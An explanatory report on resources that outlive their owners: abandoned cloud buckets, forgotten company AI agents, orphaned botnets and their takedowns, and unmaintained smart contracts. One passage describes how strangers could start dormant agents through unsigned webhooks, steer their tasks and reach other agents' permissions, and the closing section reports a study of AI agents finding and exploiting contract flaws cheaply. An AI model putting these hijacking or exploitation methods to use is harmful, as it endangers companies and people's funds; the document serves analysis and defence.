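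Amazon introduced a more direct remedy for storage names on 12 March 2026. AWS's *Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets* (2026) announced that customers could create buckets in a namespace reserved for their own account. These names include the account number, and no other account can ever use them. However, the shared pool is still the default, so customers have to choose the new kind of name, and they cannot rename existing buckets. A program can also check which account owns a bucket before using it, but someone would have to find the forgotten program and add the check.

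AWS's *Migrate to Amazon S3 account regional namespaces* advises that the safest course for an old bucket with a shared name is to keep it indefinitely, even if it is empty. This advice is sound, though it makes it harder to reduce the number of ownerless resources. An empty bucket costs next to nothing, but someone at the company now has to remember why it exists, or the next person to tidy the account will delete it.

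### Agents left behind by staff

A company's AI agents lose their owners in much the same way as its servers do. Closing a departing employee's account does not affect an agent that has its own service account or key, as with the analyst's stock checker, and the only record of whom the agent works for may be a line in its own settings. Someone reports a departure, but an agent can also lose its owner when a project is cancelled, a team is reorganised or everyone forgets about the agent, and none of these prompts anyone to close an account.

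Keys that never expire make this worse. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), which uses data from thousands of the company's monitoring customers, tracks the share of cloud identities with access keys more than three years old. Between 2023 and 2026, that share rose from 20% to 30% for users in Amazon's cloud and from about 17% to 29% for Google Cloud service accounts. For applications in Microsoft's Entra ID, it fell to about 13% from a peak of about 17% in 2024. Some of these old keys may still be in daily use, so the figures don't show how many have been abandoned. AI services are also adding long-lived keys. Microsoft's cloud creates them by default for its AI resources, and Datadog found that 97% of the organisations using those resources had left that setting unchanged.

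The most direct figures on forgotten agents come from a vendor, Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the results in October. About 76% of the agents that were still switched on had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not in 180 days. Across all the agents, 19% had keys or tokens in their settings that never expired, and 70% had a connection that Arrakis classed as sensitive, a broad class that includes marketing platforms as well as cloud storage. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, said this happens because "in most companies nobody owns" an agent once it falls out of use.

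These percentages describe Arrakis's customers, and there is no good reason to apply them to companies in general. Businesses that pay for agent security may have more agents than most, or may look after them better, and Arrakis benefits if the problem looks large. The count also covers only agents that were still switched on, and leaving out properly retired agents raises the dormant share. Some agents run only once a quarter and would count as dormant after 60 days even when working as planned. The 180-day figure mostly avoids this problem and is the better one to use, but the study lasted only 12 weeks, so the figure depends on how complete the older run records were. With those allowances, the data support the narrower conclusion that agents idle for half a year but still switched on were common among these customers.

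A dormant agent does no harm while it stays dormant, so the risk depends largely on who can start it. About a quarter of the dormant agents in Arrakis's sample would start in response to an unsigned webhook from outside the company. A webhook is a web address that starts a program when it receives a message, and if the message is unsigned, the program cannot verify who sent it. In some cases, anyone who knew the address could start the agent, which would then act with all its stored credentials without the caller needing to see them. If the agent also treats the message as part of its task, the caller may be able to influence what it does. Some agents could pass work to others with different permissions, so a stranger who started one agent might get results from systems that agent could not reach by itself.

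Abandoned buckets and dangling records both do little harm until someone other than the owner takes them over. The Emscripten bucket's name may have been free for nine years without hurting anyone, but a criminal could have claimed it and begun serving malware at any time. Missing patches on a comatose server also matter only when an intruder arrives. The harm then depends less on what the resource was doing than on what its new controller can still make other systems do. An unused bucket whose files thousands of machines will run is therefore more dangerous than a busy server that no other system trusts.

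The pattern has exceptions. The financial company in Pauley's example was sending its data to the next customer at that address, whether or not that customer wanted it. An ownerless process that is still running can also do damage by itself. If a supplier changed its catalogue format, for example, the wholesaler's stock checker could misreport stock for months. Researchers who study takeovers are unlikely to see much of this kind of damage.

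Arrakis counted the agents that a stranger could start, whether or not a stranger had started them. Research on dangling records similarly focused on possible abuse until 2024, when Frieß and colleagues showed that attackers had been exploiting the records for years, mostly for search spam, a use that earlier researchers had not considered.

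## Botnets that run on after their operators leave

A stranger who claimed one of watchTowr's abandoned buckets could control a machine only if that machine ran the file it downloaded. A botnet's computers are easier to control, because the malicious software on them is built to carry out remote commands. Its principal is the criminal or spy who spread it, and the computers' owners usually don't know it is there. If the principal loses interest, the software no longer has an owner, but it still runs on computers that belong to thousands of other people, and removing it means changing those computers.

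### How an infection survives without its operator

PlugX is a spying tool that Chinese state-linked groups have used for more than 15 years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*, which an FBI agent swore in December 2024, describes the version discussed here. This version adds entries to the Windows registry, a database of settings, so that it runs each time someone turns the computer on. It then contacts a command server at an internet address written into the program and carries out any command it receives. If nothing comes back, it tries again later.

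A failed request to a command server uses almost none of the infected computer's resources. Command servers often go offline, so a botnet whose programs stopped contacting them after a few failed requests would soon shrink. Malware writers therefore have good reason to make their programs keep retrying, and little reason to give them an end date. The infection ends when someone cleans, replaces or stops using the computer.

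These repeated requests make an abandoned botnet easy to observe. Anyone who gains control of the address can put a server there and log the computers that contact it. When defenders do this, the server is called a sinkhole. The sinkhole cuts off the former operator but leaves every infection in place unless it also sends a removal command.

### The $7 takeover of PlugX

In 2020, a group that researchers call Mustang Panda gave one version of PlugX the ability to spread by USB drive. A person who opens an infected drive sees an ordinary-looking drive icon. Clicking it runs the worm, which opens a hidden folder containing the person's own files, so nothing seems wrong. The worm also copies itself to the computer, which then infects other flash drives plugged into it. The worm gathers certain files in another hidden folder on the drive, which lets the drive carry data out of networks that have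 no internet connection.

*A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* (Szappanos) described outbreaks in Papua New Guinea, Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria. All the samples contacted the same address. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) recounts how two researchers at the French security firm Sekoia scanned that address on 21 September 2023 and got no reply. They acquired the address for $7 and set up a simple web server, which received about 1,000 requests a second.

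Between 90,000 and 100,000 different addresses contacted the sinkhole each day. Over six months, the total passed 2.5 million addresses in more than 170 countries. According to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*, about 15 countries accounted for over 80% of the infections in a one-day snapshot. Nigeria, India, Iran, Indonesia and the United States were among the most affected.

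Unlike the attackers Frieß and colleagues studied, Sekoia sought one particular IP address and got it. Aimé and Meslay report that the same method has worked in other cases.

The address also gave Sekoia control of the infected computers. PlugX encrypts its traffic with a two-part key. Researchers can read one part in the program, and the command server supplies the other. The program never checks whether the server belongs to its operator. A criminal who paid $7 for the address, or anyone able to intercept traffic to it, could therefore have run any program on the infected computers.

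### Why addresses are not machines

Counting internet addresses is an unreliable way to count infected computers. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), a study of the older Conficker botnet, explains how this method can overcount or undercount them. German internet providers typically give a home connection a new address every 24 hours, so one infected computer could appear as seven in a week's log, whereas a Dutch subscriber may keep the same address for months. The count is too low when many infected computers share a public address, as computers do in most offices. Some providers share addresses across much of their network, and Asghari and colleagues left India out of their study for that reason.

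Researchers handled changing addresses by counting how many appeared each hour. An hourly count misses computers that are switched off, but it distorts comparisons between countries much less than a count over a longer period, and it is good enough to measure how fast a botnet shrinks.

For PlugX, the daily count of addresses is a better guide to the number of infected computers than the six-month total of 2.5 million, because a computer is less likely to use several addresses in a day than in six months. The daily count could still be too low in countries where many people share addresses, and it leaves out computers without an internet connection, which the worm's design allowed it to reach.

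### Two ways to remove it

Aimé and Meslay worked out two ways to use the sinkhole to clean the computers. The server could send PlugX's built-in command to delete itself, or it could send Sekoia's own small program, which would also clean an infected USB drive.

| | Built-in self-delete command | Custom payload |
|---|---|---|
| What the server sends | One reply, the same for every computer | Six replies, which deliver and start a program |
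| Effect on the computer | Removes PlugX | Removes PlugX |
| Effect on a USB drive | None | Removes PlugX if the drive is plugged in at that moment |
| Effect on the owner's files | None that the FBI found in its tests | Moves files on the drive back to their usual place and deletes the copies that PlugX gathered |

Neither method reaches computers that never go online or USB drives that are unplugged when it runs. Such a drive keeps its copy of the worm, and the next person to open it can infect a clean computer. The custom payload could clean more drives if it stayed on the computer, but that would mean installing a permanent program on a stranger's machine.

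Sekoia could have sent the self-delete command to every computer that contacted it, but it worried about the legal consequences and left the decision to national authorities, under a scheme it called sovereign disinfection. Each country would list the networks it was willing to have cleaned, and for three months the sinkhole would answer any PlugX request from those networks with a removal command or payload. The list was necessary because a computer in one country may reach the internet through another, for example by satellite or through a VPN server.

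### What the police removed

French police had control of the command server by July 2024, Courthouse News reports, and they led the clean-up with Sekoia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for records of infections on their networks, 22 were interested in removing them, and ten went ahead. The campaign mostly used the self-delete command. It sent 59,475 payloads to 5,539 addresses, an average of nearly eleven each. An address would receive repeat payloads if several computers shared it or if a computer caught the worm again from a drive.

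The FBI ran the American part under nine successive warrants, from August 2024 to 3 January 2025. When an infected computer contacted the server, the FBI and its French partners used PlugX's own functions to request the computer's address. If the address was in the United States, they sent the self-delete command. The U.S. Department of Justice's January 2025 announcement, *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, puts the total at about 4,258 computers and networks.

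At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. Computers whose addresses changed probably account for much of the gap between that figure and 4,258, but nobody has established how much. In mid-December 2024, after more than three months of deletions, the FBI was still removing infections at a steady rate and believed that many remained. Many computers were evidently still infected when the last warrant expired.

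Even if the American deletions and the 5,539 addresses do not overlap, they total fewer than 10,000. Before the campaign, at least 90,000 addresses contacted the sinkhole each day. The removals worked where authorities authorised them, but they reached a small part of the botnet.

### Objections to changing strangers' computers

The FBI relied on Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. Before 2016, a federal judge could generally authorise searches only within their own district. An amendment that year lets one judge authorise remote searches across the country when an investigation concerns computers damaged without permission in five or more districts. The rule covers searching computers and seizing or copying their data. The FBI treated PlugX as both evidence and a tool of crime, and treated deleting it as a seizure.

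Edgar (2024), in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*, objects to this legal theory. He considers earlier deletions of malware from home routers valuable and apparently harmless, but points out that the routers' owners were victims and that the purpose was to clean up an infection, not to gather evidence for a trial. A magistrate judge hears only the government's side and must decide whether there is probable cause, but not whether the operation might go wrong. Edgar worries that the same reasoning could justify deleting file-sharing programs, or encryption software if Congress ever banned it.

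He proposes that Congress pass a law for such operations. The law would cover only hijacked devices, forbid investigators to copy other data, let courts get independent technical advice, and require a report on the results. The PlugX operation already met the first two conditions, so the law would mainly have added the technical advice and the report.

Bellovin (2015), a computer scientist, raised an older, technical objection when he commented on the rule before its amendment. He warned that a method that works on most computers may fail on some and damage them, and that no amount of testing can rule this out. He also asked how investigators who didn't know where a computer was could know whether its country would consent to a search. The PlugX operation carried less of these risks than most because the FBI used a command already in the malware, tested it first, and checked each computer's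 IP address before sending it, although an IP address can give the wrong country.

Owners found out only afterwards, through their internet providers. The FBI had asked the court to delay notice because publicity might prompt the hackers to change the malware. That reason looks weak. Aimé and Meslay had already described their takeover at a public conference in April 2024, and this version of PlugX contacted only the address they had acquired.

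The main alternative to remote deletion is to notify owners and let them remove the malware themselves. When the FBI took down the Coreflood botnet in 2011, internet providers notified customers and offered them removal tools, and the number of infected machines in the United States fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000. Edgar takes the machines still infected as proof that voluntary clean-up has limits. But the reduction was much larger than the PlugX deletions achieved, so notification deserves a serious attempt before anyone deletes software remotely.

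### Conficker: six years of voluntary clean-up

Notification was much less effective against Conficker, which began spreading in November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. Each day, an infected computer generated a new list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them. The operators needed to register only one of those names to give orders, so defenders had to register or block them all. A later version raised the number to 50,000 a day. An industry coalition, the Conficker Working Group, mostly kept up, and the operators abandoned the botnet.

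Asghari and colleagues used the sinkhole's records for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. With the attackers gone, the numbers mainly reflected how fast people cleaned or replaced their computers. After the peak, a simple formula fitted the decline in each country well:

bots(*t*) = *H* e^(−*γ*(*t* − *t*ₚ))

Here *H* is the number of infections at the peak, *t*ₚ is the week of the peak, and *γ* is the rate of decline per week. The median *γ* was 0.009, so the number of infections fell by 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or about 37%, each year. The decline was about 23% a year in countries where it was slow and over 50% where it was fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

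Australia, Germany, Japan and a few other countries had national programmes to speed up the cleanup. Typically, a centre collected records of infections, internet providers passed warnings to their customers, and a website or call centre helped people remove the malware. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries cleaned up faster. Their test gave a *p*-value of 0.54, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large more than half the time. With so few programmes to compare, the test could easily have missed a modest effect, but it should have detected a large one.

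Most of the infections were on the networks of home internet customers, the group the programmes focused on, so that focus doesn't explain the result. Participants in the German and Dutch programmes said they had sent Conficker data to providers. The providers may have ignored it because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. Two North American providers that warned customers said some customers ignored repeated notices and others caught Conficker again soon after removing it.

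National conditions predicted how widely Conficker spread much better than how quickly it disappeared. A country's digital development and its rate of unlicensed software use together explained 78% of the variation in peak infections, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Other things being equal, the peak was 5.5 times as high in countries with high rates of unlicensed use as in countries with low rates. One likely reason is that people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates. Clean-up speed correlated only weakly (0.26) with how quickly a country replaced Windows XP and Vista. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than those systems did, so its victims were apparently less likely than other people to replace their computers.

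Ignoring computers still infected with Conficker was a mistake even though Conficker itself was inactive, because a computer that still has an old infection is probably open to new ones. Asghari and colleagues compared their Conficker sinkhole records with those of GameOver Zeus, a newer botnet, and found that 15% of the GameOver Zeus IP addresses also appeared in the Conficker records. Comparing the records day by day, which reduces errors from changing addresses, gave 6%.

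### How many infections remain

Around 2015, nearly seven years after the Conficker worm appeared, DomainTools reported more than 700,000 Conficker addresses. There seems to be no public count for 2025 or 2026. If the million or so infections of 2014 had continued to fall by 37% a year, roughly 3,500 would remain in late 2026, or about 40,000 at 23% a year. These are only projections, and the real number could be higher because the people who have kept an infection longest may be the least likely to remove it.

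The Mozi botnet infects routers, video recorders and similar devices. Infected devices pass instructions and copies of the malware to one another, so the botnet does not depend on a central server. In late 2023, an unidentified person sent out an update that removed the malware. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day in 2025, compared with about 17,000 in a 2022 study.

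No one appears to be maintaining Mozi. The newest flaw it exploits dates from 2022, and the researchers saw no new instructions during their measurements. Half of the infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours, so the botnet maintains its size by continually infecting devices. At one internet provider in Pakistan, the number of addresses spreading Mozi even grew from 4 to 1,014, possibly because old, vulnerable devices had come online.

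An ownerless program that does not spread will disappear as people replace their machines, but one that spreads can last as long as there are vulnerable devices to infect, so Conficker's steady decline is not a general rule. Many Mozi devices are still instructed to contact a website that is offline but whose name is still registered. Mohammed and colleagues warn that the botnet's creators could use it again.

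### Emotet's removal date

Emotet spread through spam email and installed other criminals' malware, including ransomware. Its operators were still active in January 2021, when police in several countries gained access to its servers. Infected computers contacted a list of dozens of servers about every fifteen minutes and regularly downloaded updates. Police replaced one update file with their own, as an FBI agent explained in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021). The new file changed Emotet's encryption keys and replaced its list of servers with ones the police controlled, so the operators could no longer reach any computer that downloaded it.

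Hasherezade and Segura (2021), who analysed the file for the security company Malwarebytes, also found a routine that would uninstall Emotet after 25 April 2021. An earlier report had misread the date as 25 March because the code counts months from zero, so 3 means April. Germany's federal police led the removal. According to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*, they said the three-month wait let them collect evidence and identify affected systems, so that owners could clean their computers fully. By mid-April, more than 50,000 systems were contacting the police servers.

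This applied Nelson's expiration to malware. Once a computer had the file, the removal ran off the computer's own clock and needed no further message. The FBI's PlugX deletions, by contrast, could reach a computer only if it contacted the server while a warrant was in force.

However, the file had to reach each computer while it was online. About 2,000 computers in the United States had received it by 19 February 2021, but thousands of other recently infected computers had not. SearchSecurity's statement that the operation uninstalled all remaining copies of Emotet is therefore too strong. The file also did not remove any other malware that Emotet had installed, which could be more dangerous than Emotet itself.

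The FBI was less directly involved than with PlugX because foreign police had replaced the file. It still asked for a warrant, "out of an abundance of caution", in case a court treated the work as a joint operation. The agent who asked the court to approve the file's distribution described how it would cut off the operators but did not mention the removal date. An independent technical adviser of the kind Edgar proposes might have noticed the omission.

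### Commands on a public blockchain

The operations against PlugX and Emotet worked because defenders could take over a place that infected computers contacted. In February 2026, Qrator Labs' *Exploring Aeternum C2* described malware, on sale to criminals, that has no such place. Aeternum's operator writes commands into smart contracts on Polygon, a public blockchain. Infected computers read them through public gateways, servers that let any program read the blockchain.

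Seizing a server is no longer enough, because the command stays on all the blockchain's other computers when one is taken offline. There is no domain name to suspend and no hosting company that can delete the command. The Hacker News (2026) reports that only whoever holds the key to the operator's wallet can change or remove the command.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Aeternum Botnet Shifts Command Control to Polygon Blockchain* reports that an earlier botnet, Glupteba, used the Bitcoin blockchain only as a backup, and that Google said its 2021 disruption of Glupteba cut infections by 78%. Aeternum uses the Polygon blockchain as its main channel. In May 2026, Qrator Labs' *Void Botnet uses Ethereum smart contracts for seizure-resistant C2* reported a second product of this kind, from a different developer and on a different blockchain. Qrator based its account of Aeternum on the seller's documentation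 and screenshots. These are good evidence of what criminals can buy, but not of how many computers are infected.

If the operator of such a botnet dies or loses the key, the last command stays on the blockchain and infected computers keep reading it. Nobody can do what Sekoia did, because there is no abandoned address to acquire and no way to reply with a self-delete command. Criminals can't take over the channel either, so in that respect it is safer than PlugX's. Police who obtained the key, perhaps by arresting the operator, could write a new command. Network operators could also block the gateways, but legitimate applications use them too, and the malware may be able to switch to others. Otherwise, someone has to remove the malware from each computer, which went slowly with Conficker.

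## Smart contracts that no one maintains or can switch off

A program on a public blockchain stays available after its author leaves, and often even the author cannot remove it. Aeternum's operator relies on this property, which any developer can use. Most developers use it for finance, so some contracts still hold other people's money years after their makers left.

### How a contract lasts without an owner

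On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, a developer deploys a contract by sending a transaction that contains its code. The contract gets an address, and every node (a computer that keeps its own copy of the blockchain) stores the code. To use the contract, someone sends its address a transaction naming the function to run. Every node then runs the function and must reach the same result, because the nodes have to agree on who holds what afterwards. If one node is switched off, the contract stays available as long as the others keep running.

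Qureshi explains in a guide for programmers that the developer pays a small amount of ether, Ethereum's currency, to deploy a contract, and each caller pays for the computation they request. Nobody pays to keep the contract on Ethereum, although some other blockchains charge rent for storage. None of the contracts described below stopped because of an unpaid bill, whereas the wholesaler's forgotten server would stop if the company closed its cloud account.

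A smart contract does nothing between calls, so after four years without one it is exactly as its last caller left it. It has no schedule or goal, so it can't drift from its purpose or start a new task as an AI agent can. It resembles the dormant company agents that start when an unsigned message arrives, except that its balance is public and its source code often is too. The danger comes from the next caller, who could be a person or an agent with its own wallet.

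Many contracts reserve special powers for one address, and whoever has the secret key to that address can use them. An owner key might let its holder pause withdrawals or destroy the contract, and an upgrade key lets its holder replace the code. The code at an address normally can't change, so developers put the money in a small contract called a proxy, which passes each call to a second contract containing the logic. Whoever holds the upgrade key can change which second contract the proxy uses.

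A developer gives up these powers by sending a transaction that removes them from the contract or assigns them to an address nobody controls. The change is irreversible, and anyone can verify it. The contract is then immutable and will keep running as written, with any mistakes it contains.

### The Parity freeze

Parity Technologies, which made Ethereum software, offered a wallet that required several people's signatures before it would pay out. In July 2017, hackers used a bug in the wallet to steal over $30 million, and Parity deployed a corrected design the next day. The law firm Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted* (2017) explains that, in the new design, each customer's wallet was a small contract that relied on one shared library contract for its main functions, including sending ether. Sharing the library saved customers from paying to deploy the same code again.

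Parity had made the library by changing an audited wallet as little as possible. According to Parity's post-mortem, which Sophos quotes, the library therefore still needed to be initialised, as a wallet does, and still had a function for destroying itself at the end of its life. The first person to initialise it would become its owner, and anyone could do so. A GitHub user pointed this out in August and advised Parity to initialise the library itself, but Parity didn't.

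On 6 November, a user called devops199 ran it. According to the timeline in *Parity Multisig Wallet Bug Locks 513k ETH* (2017), devops199 became the library's sole owner at 14:33 UTC, destroyed the library at 15:25 and reported this on Parity's GitHub page at 15:54. The wallets still held their ether and their owners still had their keys, but the code for sending the ether was gone. The wallets also had no function for linking to a new library.

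Bitcoinist's *Ethereum Community Votes 330 Million Parity Refund Request* puts the frozen funds at 513,774.16 ether in 587 wallets, although Parity's tracker listed 584. The ether was worth over $150 million at the time. According to Cryptonewz (2017), Polkadot, a blockchain project from Parity's founder Gavin Wood, accounted for $98 million of it.

Restoring access required a hard fork, a change to the blockchain that takes effect only if the people running the nodes adopt it. Ethereum had done this in 2016, after a thief exploited an investment fund called The DAO. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017) records that the fork moved ether from a list of accounts into a withdrawal contract without changing Ethereum's rules. People who rejected the fork kept the unaltered blockchain running as Ethereum Classic.

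EIP-867, one of two rescue proposals that followed the Parity freeze, would have set a standard procedure for recovering lost ether and required evidence that the recovery would harm nobody. In the model application on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site, 328 people send 501 ether to an address that a fundraiser has published by mistake. The developer Yoichi Hirai, who supervised changes to the software, resigned over the proposal in February 2018. Cryptonewz (2018) reports that more than 80 comments appeared on GitHub within a day, most of them opposed.

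EIP-999 dealt only with Parity's library. It proposed restoring the library's code in a patched version that nobody could claim or destroy (*EIP-999* discussion thread). A week-long vote went against the proposal, but its author had not endorsed the vote, and the argument continued into July, when the developer Afri Schoedon asked to mark the proposal "accepted" because he saw no technical objections. Opponents filed a rival request to mark it "rejected" (Cryptonewz, 2018), and no fork followed.

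The objections were mostly about who should decide. One opponent in the *EIP-999* thread argued that a rescue would let a small minority choose which transactions counted and would shift value away from everyone else who held ether, presumably because the frozen coins made the rest scarcer. Another said that many people had lost ether by mistake, and that choosing whom to rescue would invite bribery. A third called it moral hazard to rescue a large company while ignoring people with smaller losses and less influence.

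These objections have some force, because EIP-999 would have helped one well-connected group and left the fundraiser's 328 contributors, if they had been real, with nothing. But it would have taken no ether from anyone's account, and few people doubted who owned the frozen wallets. The owners couldn't move their money even though they were alive, easy to find and agreed on what they wanted.

### Aztec Connect

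Aztec Connect let people use financial services on Ethereum privately. It was a rollup, a system that gathers many users' transactions into a batch and settles it on Ethereum with a mathematical proof that the transactions are valid. Its maker, Aztec Labs, ran the sequencer, the program that assembled the batches.

In March 2023, Aztec announced in *A giant leap toward a fully programmable encrypted zkRollup* that it would retire Aztec Connect because it could not support both that system and a successor. Users would have a year to withdraw without fees. After 31 March 2024, the company would stop the sequencer and give up its permissions, and withdrawals would become "highly technical". Aztec Labs gave up its keys in April 2024.

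Some users missed the deadline. In *(I wasn't paying attention) ETH still on Aztec Connect after March 31st* (2024), a user who had deposited ether in late 2022 asked how to retrieve it, and the reply linked to software that let users run the rollup themselves. Other users had probably lost their keys or forgotten about the money.

On 14 June 2026, an attacker took about $2.19 million in a single transaction. Rekt, a site that publishes anonymous accounts of cryptocurrency thefts, explains how the attack worked in *Aztec Connect*, drawing on Aztec Labs' incident report and an analysis by the security company SlowMist.

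1. The proof system checked transactions in groups of 32, including any unused places. The settlement code on Ethereum, which moved the real money, processed only as many transactions as the batch declared.
2. The attacker submitted a batch that declared one transaction but contained two. The first was harmless, and the second was a large deposit.
3. The proof covered both transactions, so the rollup's records credited the attacker with the deposit. The settlement code stopped after the first and never collected the money.
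4. After seven batches of this kind, the attacker submitted seven more that withdrew the invented balances as real ether and tokens.

The next morning, someone using a different wallet took about $88,000 more through the same flaw. The security company Blockaid had detected the first attacker's preparations six minutes before the theft. Blockaid acknowledges in *$2.19M Drained on Aztec* (2026) that the warning could not change the outcome, because nobody could pause the contract or freeze the funds. Aztec Labs said that day that it held no admin keys and that the system "cannot be paused or upgraded by us". In 2023, when it still had the keys, the company paid $450,000 for a report of another critical flaw in the same code and fixed it.

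According to Blockaid, Aztec Labs gave up control so that users could keep withdrawing without its help. Others therefore had to be able to submit batches once the company's sequencer stopped, and Aztec told users in its documentation that anyone could. The attackers also used this open access, though Rekt treats it as a contributing condition rather than the flaw itself. Rekt also asks whether the flaw arrived with an upgrade on 10 April 2024 that reportedly had no outside audit. If so, Aztec Labs introduced the flaw shortly before giving up its power to fix it.

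On 17 June, an attacker took about $2.2 million from a different Aztec product, a 2021 payments system that the company had retired in 2022. The security company BlockSec, quoted in The Block's *Aztec investigates $2 million exploit of deprecated payments product* (2026), found a related weakness but not the same bug. The attacker used an "escape hatch" meant to let users withdraw if the sequencer stopped. According to Rekt's *Aztec Bridge*, Aztec's developers had removed the faulty escape hatch from their code years earlier, but the contract on Ethereum still accepted proofs made for it.

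During the 2024 wind-down, someone had also registered a standard test account as an authorised operator of that system. The keys to such accounts are public, because programming tools give every developer the same ones. The next morning, a second attacker used the account to take the remaining 0.76 ether.

### Truebit, and how large the losses are

Truebit lost far more on 8 January 2026. Its contract dated from 2021 and sold tokens called TRU at a price that rose with the number bought. It also bought them back. CertiK's *Truebit Incident Analysis* (2026) reconstructs the price calculation as:

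price = (100·*a*²·*R* + 200·*S*·*a*·*R*) / (25·*S*²)

Here *a* is the number of tokens requested, *S* the number already in existence and *R* the contract's ether reserve. Ethereum's whole numbers go up to 2²⁵⁶ − 1, and in contracts written with older tools, a larger result starts again from zero. The attacker requested about 240 million tokens, just enough to push the numerator past the limit. The small remainder, divided by 25·*S*², came to less than one unit of Ethereum's smallest denomination, so the contract rounded the price down to zero. The correct price would have been about 177,000 ether. The attacker sold the free tokens back to the contract, repeated the process with larger amounts and left with 8,535 ether, worth about $26 million.

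Truebit's code, unlike Aztec Connect's, could probably have been fixed by someone with an upgrade key, since CertiK's record of the attack shows the calls passing through an upgradeable proxy. Such a key protects users only if someone is looking for flaws in time to fix them. Rekt's *Truebit* (2026) found no published audit or public source code, and the company took two hours to acknowledge the theft.

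| Contract | Date | Loss | Condition before the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1inch, old trading component | March 2025 | $5.0 million | Obsolete |
| Abracadabra, old lending contracts | October 2025 | $1.8 million | Retired but still active |
| Aevo, old vaults | December 2025 | $2.7 million | Old product, flaw in its upgrade controls |
| Rari Capital | December 2025 | About $2 million | Project had ceased operating |
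| Truebit | January 2026 | About $26 million | Unmaintained, probably upgradeable |
| Transit Finance, 2022 contract | May 2026 | $1.88 million | Retired |
| Raydium, old trading pools | 2026 | $1.34 million | Retired, no longer shown to users |
| Aztec Connect | June 2026 | $2.28 million | Retired, immutable |
| Aztec payments product | June 2026 | $2.2 million | Retired, immutable |

Trade sites' totals for such losses can be incomplete. CryptoSlate's *The next DeFi drain could come from legacy contracts everyone forgot* counts eight clear cases since March 2025, with losses of $10.8 million, which matches the sum of the figures it lists. Its broader count of about ten cases comes to $22.5 million. That is less than Truebit alone lost, so the count must leave out Truebit, and it also leaves out Aztec. The two extra cases are probably Aevo's vaults and a neglected pool at Yearn, because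 the losses Rekt gives for them add up to the additional $11.7 million.

Adding Truebit, Rari and both Aztec products brings the broader total to about $55 million. Including the $128 million theft from Balancer in November 2025, which Rekt also lists, would bring it to about $183 million. But Balancer's contracts were old, not retired, and had been through several audits, according to DL News' *Truebit hit by $26m exploit as attackers increasingly target older DeFi protocols*. Even the highest total is small compared with the more than $2.5 billion that thieves took from cryptocurrency projects in 2025 alone.

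In several of these cases, an organization still existed to compensate users. Raydium covered its loss from its treasury, Huma Finance did the same for a smaller theft, and Transit Finance promised compensation. Aztec Labs also still exists, but Rekt found no compensation plan for Aztec Connect's users.

### What it costs to search old code

For years, many flawed contracts were safe in practice because finding the flaw would have cost more than the contract held. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, measured how far AI agents have reduced that cost. They first tested ten AI models on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together, the models produced working attacks on 207 of them in simulation, but the flaws were public, so the models might have learned about some of them in training.

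In October 2025, the researchers therefore gave the agents contracts with no known flaws. They started with 9.4 million recent contracts on Binance Smart Chain, another public blockchain, and kept 2,849 tokens that had public source code, recent trading and at least $1,000 available to trade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each had one attempt at every contract, on a simulated copy of the blockchain. Both found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in the simulation. GPT-5's attempts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract.

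A search pays for itself when

*p* × *V* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of finding a usable flaw in a contract, *V* is the average gain from one and *c* is the cost of searching a contract. In this test, *p* was 2 in 2,849 and *V* was $1,847, so the expected gain was $1.30 per contract, eight cents more than the cost. With only two finds, a slightly different sample could easily have produced a loss. The result is more useful as a sign of where the threshold was in late 2025.

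That threshold has probably fallen since then, because the cost of a successful attack was already dropping quickly. Across four generations of Claude models, the amount of text a model had to process for a successful attack fell by about 70%. Xiao and colleagues calculate that an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many successful attacks for the same money as six months earlier. If the whole search became cheaper at that rate, the average gain needed to break even would fall from $1,738 to about $510 in another six months. But most of the cost came from searches that found nothing, which may not get cheaper as quickly.

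The 2,849 contracts were all new, so the test does not directly measure the risk to old ones. An old contract has survived more attempted attacks, which is some evidence that it is sound, but its programmers may have made mistakes that others have since learned to avoid, as Truebit's did. If nobody can change the contract, each new model searches the same code with more skill, so an earlier model's failure to find a flaw becomes less reassuring. Xiao and colleagues also found that the gain from an attack depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and hardly at all on the attack's complexity. A forgotten balance is therefore worth stealing even if the contract has no current users.

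There is some evidence that attackers have already turned to older code. CertiK counted 73 exploited code flaws in contracts at least a year old in the first half of 2026, compared with 45 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate more than tripled (LCX, 2026). Natalie Newson, an investigator at CertiK, considers this circumstantial evidence that attackers are using AI, but says it is difficult to prove for any particular theft. The number of contracts more than a year old is also growing, though probably not fast enough to explain a tripling.

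Developers can use the same agents to find flaws before attackers do, but a warning helps only if someone can receive it and act. Xiao and colleagues wrote to the developers about one of the two new flaws and got no reply. While the researchers were arranging a rescue, an anonymous well-meaning hacker removed the money and returned it to its owners. For the other flaw, they found no way to contact the developer, and four days later an attacker took about $1,000.

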